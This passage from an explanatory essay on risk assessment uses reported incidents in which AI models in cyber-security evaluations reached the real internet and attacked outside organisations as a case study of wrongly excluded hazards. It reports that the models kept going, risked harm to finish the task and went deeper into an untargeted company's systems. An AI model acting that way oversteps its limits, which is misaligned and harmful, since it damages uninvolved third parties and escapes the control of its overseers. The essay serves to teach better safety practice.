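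Assuming that the model was isolated had much the same effect as rating the risk "not applicable", since there seems little point in estimating how likely a model is to attack outsiders it cannot reach. Anthropic concedes that a test environment with only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk", though it does not mention a risk matrix or a formal "not applicable" rating.

The test environment resembles the student-loan chatbot with the lock. The models had the skills to attack systems on the internet, and only the network configuration was supposed to keep them from reaching it. That configuration is a control that can fail, so an assessor should estimate how reliable it is. An assessor who treats it as proof that the hazard does not apply will skip that estimate.

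### The models' part in the incidents

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of *alignment*, meaning how well the models' behaviour matches what their developers intend. It argued that the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic withdrew this explanation in an assessment published on 9 September, because it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their situation. It now found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and were willing to risk harm to complete the task.

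The two explanations correspond to applicability and likelihood. The open connection made the hazard applicable, and the models' behaviour once online determined how likely an attack was. Anthropic studied that behaviour by rerunning the models from points in the original transcripts. Claude Mythos 5 hardly changed its behaviour when the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model had stopped by itself during the incident but continued in most of the reruns.

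Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this low rate is an average over all the runs in the review, most of which may not have combined an open connection with an exercise that drew the model towards outside targets. Anthropic later rebuilt the Mythos 5 exercise as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of the simulated runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30 per cent. These rates may not carry over to the real internet, because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Even so, the difference between one in 23,500 and 80 per cent suggests that outsiders were safe mainly because the conditions were rare, and that the model's restraint contributed very little.

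This is the same denominator problem as in the hospital example. Someone who saw only the average might conclude that a model with internet access would almost never attack a real system.

### A second wrong exclusion

The July review was itself incomplete. It relied on an AI agent to search the runs in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found another set of runs that had internet access. One contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

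The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 per cent. Claude reviewed these more closely. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

The first review's scope depended on beliefs about which environments were connected, and a mistaken belief of that kind had caused the incidents. Any audit of exclusions can have this weakness, so it should include some cases that everyone considers safe. It should also report its result cautiously. For example, after an initial scan of its own evaluations, METR (2026) writes that it currently has "no evidence" of agents hacking third parties, which leaves open that a fuller search might find some.

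Other organisations had related incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions one at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test. The model then took unauthorised actions online. The hazard applied in that test, so the open questions were how likely an unauthorised action was and whether anyone could stop it in time.

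### What changed afterwards

Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly paused its internal ones as well. It admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Before resuming the external tests, it asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to new practices, which it says it also follows itself:

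| In the July incidents | New practice |
|---|---|
| Nobody noticed that the environment was online | Testers verify the isolation before every evaluation |
| The instructions stated that the model had no internet access | The instructions tell the model not to use the internet, and list permitted targets and actions |
| Some models could not reach their intended target and looked elsewhere | Testers first confirm that the exercise has a solution |
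| Nobody stopped the runs while they were in progress | A monitor watches each run, ends it if the model goes out of bounds, and alerts a person |

Changing "You do not have internet access" to "You should not access the internet" is a small but useful change, because the new instruction still applies if the isolation fails. The original only describes the environment, so if it is false, the model has no instruction for the situation it is in. A risk assessment that states only that a hazard cannot arise has the same problem, because it leaves people without a plan if the hazard does arise.

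Anthropic also checked its recent internal evaluations and found various faulty configurations that models had used, though none led to a breach of outside systems. So the assumption of isolation had been wrong in more cases than the four incidents. Most mistakes of this kind are easy to overlook because they do no harm.

From April, the company had reassigned roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and had tightened the isolation of its own systems. But by its own account, this work did not cover evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

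### The expected cost of a wrong exclusion

Suppose a team is 97 per cent sure that a hazard does not apply to its project. If it does apply, the harmful event has a 10 per cent probability each year and would cause 1,000 units of harm, where a unit could be a thousand pounds. The team compares it with a smaller hazard that certainly applies:

| Hazard | Chance that it applies | Yearly probability if it applies | Harm in units | Expected loss in units a year |
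|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably inapplicable | 3% | 10% | 1,000 | 3 |
| Certainly applicable | 100% | 20% | 10 | 2 |

The hazard that probably doesn't apply has the larger expected loss. But if the team scores its applicability as zero, its expected loss also becomes zero and it falls to the bottom of the list, even if the harm would be a million units.

The two hazards would be equal if the team were 98 per cent sure of the exclusion. At 99 per cent, the excluded hazard still has an expected loss of 1 unit a year. The more severe the hazard, the surer the team needs to be. If it is willing to ignore expected losses below 0.1 units, it can exclude a hazard with 10 units of harm and a 10 per cent yearly probability when it is 90 per cent sure. For 1,000 units of harm at the same probability, it would need to be 99.9 per cent sure.

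In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) count reliability in "nines", where 90 per cent is one nine and 99 per cent is two. Each additional nine makes failure ten times less likely. Being 97 per cent sure amounts to about one and a half nines, and one more would reduce the expected loss from 3 units to 0.3. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that no real-world system can be completely reliable, but an assessor who enters zero because of a barrier is assuming that the barrier is.

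A year without an event should hardly reassure the team. Even if the hazard applies, there is a 90 per cent chance of such a year, so it lowers the chance that the hazard applies only from 3 to 2.7 per cent. Ten such years lower it to about 1.1 per cent, which leaves an expected loss of about 1.1 units a year. These figures also assume that somebody would notice an event, and the January incident shows how long one can go undetected.

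Small doubts also add up across a list. If a team excludes 20 hazards and is 97 per cent sure about each exclusion, and its mistakes are independent, there is a 46 per cent chance that at least one is wrong.

A check can cost much less than the loss. Suppose the team can spend 1 unit to find out for certain whether the hazard applies, and another 5 to remove it if it does. The expected cost of this approach is 1 + 0.03 × 5 = 1.15 units, while doing nothing has an expected cost of 3 units in the first year alone. If the harm were 10 units instead of 1,000, doing nothing would have an expected cost of only 0.03 units a year, and the check would probably not be worthwhile.

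The weak point is the 3 per cent, which in practice is likely to be a guess. A team can improve the estimate by reviewing old exclusions and counting how many were wrong. Including the 3 per cent again in the likelihood would wrongly reduce the expected loss to 0.09 units.

### Harm to people outside the project

The evaluations ran on dedicated computers with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems or its customers' data, so an assessor who counted only Anthropic's own assets would have found very little exposure. The organisations harmed had no part in the tests and no way of knowing about them. In one incident, a model's code ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company the model had not targeted, and the model then went further into that company's systems.

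Anthropic concludes that advanced agents can be a substantial threat even in an environment that contains no sensitive information. An assessment of exposure therefore has to include whatever the system could reach if its barriers failed. The hospital's appointment assistant is a milder example. If it can send text messages, a fault could misdirect them to people who have never been patients there.

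Outsiders are also missing when stakeholders rate severity. The city in the housing benefit example could look for claimants with irregular work, but an evaluator can't consult the owners of systems that a model might reach by accident, because nobody knows in advance who they are. Somebody has to represent them, perhaps a reviewer whose only task is to consider harm beyond the project. The developer is poorly placed to do this because it benefits from the test while others bear part of the risk.

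### Later uses and later research

As with general-purpose models, a hazard that doesn't apply today may apply once people use a system differently or others build on the work in ways its creators don't control. Hendrycks and Mazeika designed a questionnaire for this problem, the *x-risk sheet*, in which researchers answer 15 questions about their own work on AI safety. An x-risk, or existential risk, is one that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential.

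The fourth question is about a future scenario in which the research could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life. A researcher who answers "not applicable" instead describes a scenario in which the work could be highly beneficial, whereas the same answer on NIST's form would leave the remaining columns blank. But this follow-up is about benefits, so it would not by itself reveal an overlooked harm.

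The tenth question, on harm, requires researchers to name a way their work could speed up progress in AI's general capabilities or bring existential risks closer, and the wording does not offer "not applicable" as an answer. One completed example concerns a method that makes image classifiers harder to fool by training them on manipulated images. The answer is that the paper itself does not advance capabilities, but other researchers have used similar training to improve language models, which an assessment of the paper alone would have left out.

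The sheet handles its tick-box questions less well. Researchers are told to leave a box empty if it is not applicable, so an empty box can mean either "no" or "not applicable". The completed examples partly make up for this by explaining some of the empty boxes under the last question, which is open-ended.

Project teams could borrow the idea of a second question by having anyone who marks a hazard "not applicable" write one sentence about how it could come to apply. For an isolated evaluation, the sentence might be "The environment turns out to have an internet connection". This takes little time, but it depends on the writer's imagination, and a writer in a hurry can choose a far-fetched scenario that nobody will follow up.

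### Recording the reason and what would reopen it

The information security standard ISO/IEC 27001 requires an organisation to write a *statement of applicability*. In it, the organisation lists the controls it needs, gives its reasons, and states whether each control is in place. It must also justify leaving out any of the 93 controls in the annex to the standard's 2022 edition, such as rules for access and backups. ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 standard for managing AI systems, has the same requirement for its own list of controls.

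These statements cover controls rather than hazards, but the same kind of record would work for both. The standards do not require organisations to write down what would reopen each exclusion. They do require a new risk assessment at planned intervals and when significant changes occur. That would not have been enough for the evaluations if the environments had been online from the start, because there would have been no change to prompt a new assessment. A record of an exclusion therefore also needs evidence that the reason is true. For an isolated evaluation, a record might look like this:

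| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The model attacks systems outside the exercise |
| Reason for exclusion | The environment has no internet connection |
| Evidence | An engineer tried to reach outside addresses from within the environment this morning and failed |
| Severity if the reason is wrong | Serious harm to organisations that have not agreed to the test |
| What reopens the exclusion | A new supplier, configuration or model, an exercise without a solution, or an outside address in the logs |
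| Person responsible | The engineer who approves the start of the evaluation |

The evidence field matters most here. The prompt already contained the reason for the exclusion, and that reason was false. Anthropic says careful validation of every route to the internet would have helped reveal the problem earlier. If the form had required a test result, somebody would have had to run a test or leave the field visibly empty.

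The severity field keeps the hazard in view. Even a rough rating lets a manager sort the excluded hazards and see which would do the most harm if excluding them was a mistake.

### Risks that every assessment must include

Another remedy is to remove the option of excluding certain risks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, does this for providers of the most capable models. It names four risks that every provider that signs the chapter on safety and security must assess:

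| Risk | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | The model helps to cause attacks or accidents with such materials |
| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model |
| Cyber offence | The model makes large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks possible |
| Harmful manipulation | The model helps to influence people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale |

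Providers must also look for other serious risks that their models could pose. The code does not prescribe the result, so a provider may find that its model adds hardly anything to what a would-be attacker could already do, and rate the risk as low. But it must examine the model first, even if it thinks the risk is irrelevant. This moves the decision from the applicability gate to the likelihood rating, where others can question the evidence.

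Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act obliges providers of these models to assess serious risks whether or not they sign. The four categories are also broad. Anthropic's models used basic techniques against a few organisations, which falls far short of a large-scale, sophisticated attack. A company could also study its model's hacking skills thoroughly without considering whether the study itself might harm someone, and the incidents happened during this kind of work. Any required list of risks should therefore come with an assessment of the risks of the testing itself.

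Smaller organisations could draw up a short list of their own. The hospital might decide that every AI project must rate the risks of missing an emergency and disclosing patients' data, even if the project appears to involve neither. Such a list best suits hazards that would do severe or irreversible harm and that teams tend to exclude because of a barrier. If the list grows to 30 entries, teams will probably start copying their answers from the previous project.

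### Keeping the assessment usable

An assessor could object that methods exclude hazards for good reason, since catalogues such as NIST's and MIT's are very long. If every hazard stays on the list, the few that need attention may get less of it.

Anthropic's experience with training supports this objection and suggests that more warnings do not make people safer if nobody has time to consider them. Besides tests, the company builds many environments in which models practise tasks, and by spring 2026 automated checks were flagging faults in these environments faster than staff could handle. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer.

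Keeping a hazard on record takes far less work than assessing it. Suppose a team starts with 200 hazards and a full assessment takes four hours each, or 800 hours for all of them. The team excludes 170 and assesses the other 30 in 120 hours. Recording why each hazard was excluded and what would reopen it takes five minutes apiece, which adds about 14 hours. If ten of the exclusions depend on a barrier against a catastrophic hazard, testing each barrier for two hours adds another 20. The total is 154 hours, less than a fifth of the time needed to assess everything.

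The search of 481 million transcripts similarly began with a quick scan of everything, followed by a closer look at 2 per cent. It found the four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but four cases are a small test, and it would have missed any harmful run that left none of the expected signs.

The team can guard against this by also checking a few exclusions chosen at random, including some that look trivial. If it checks 50 a year and finds two that were wrong, it has a rough error rate of 4 per cent, which it can use in place of a guessed 3 per cent. If it finds none, the true rate could still be as high as 6 per cent, by the rule of thumb from the hospital example. That may be good enough for minor hazards, but an exclusion that protects outsiders from serious harm needs its own test.
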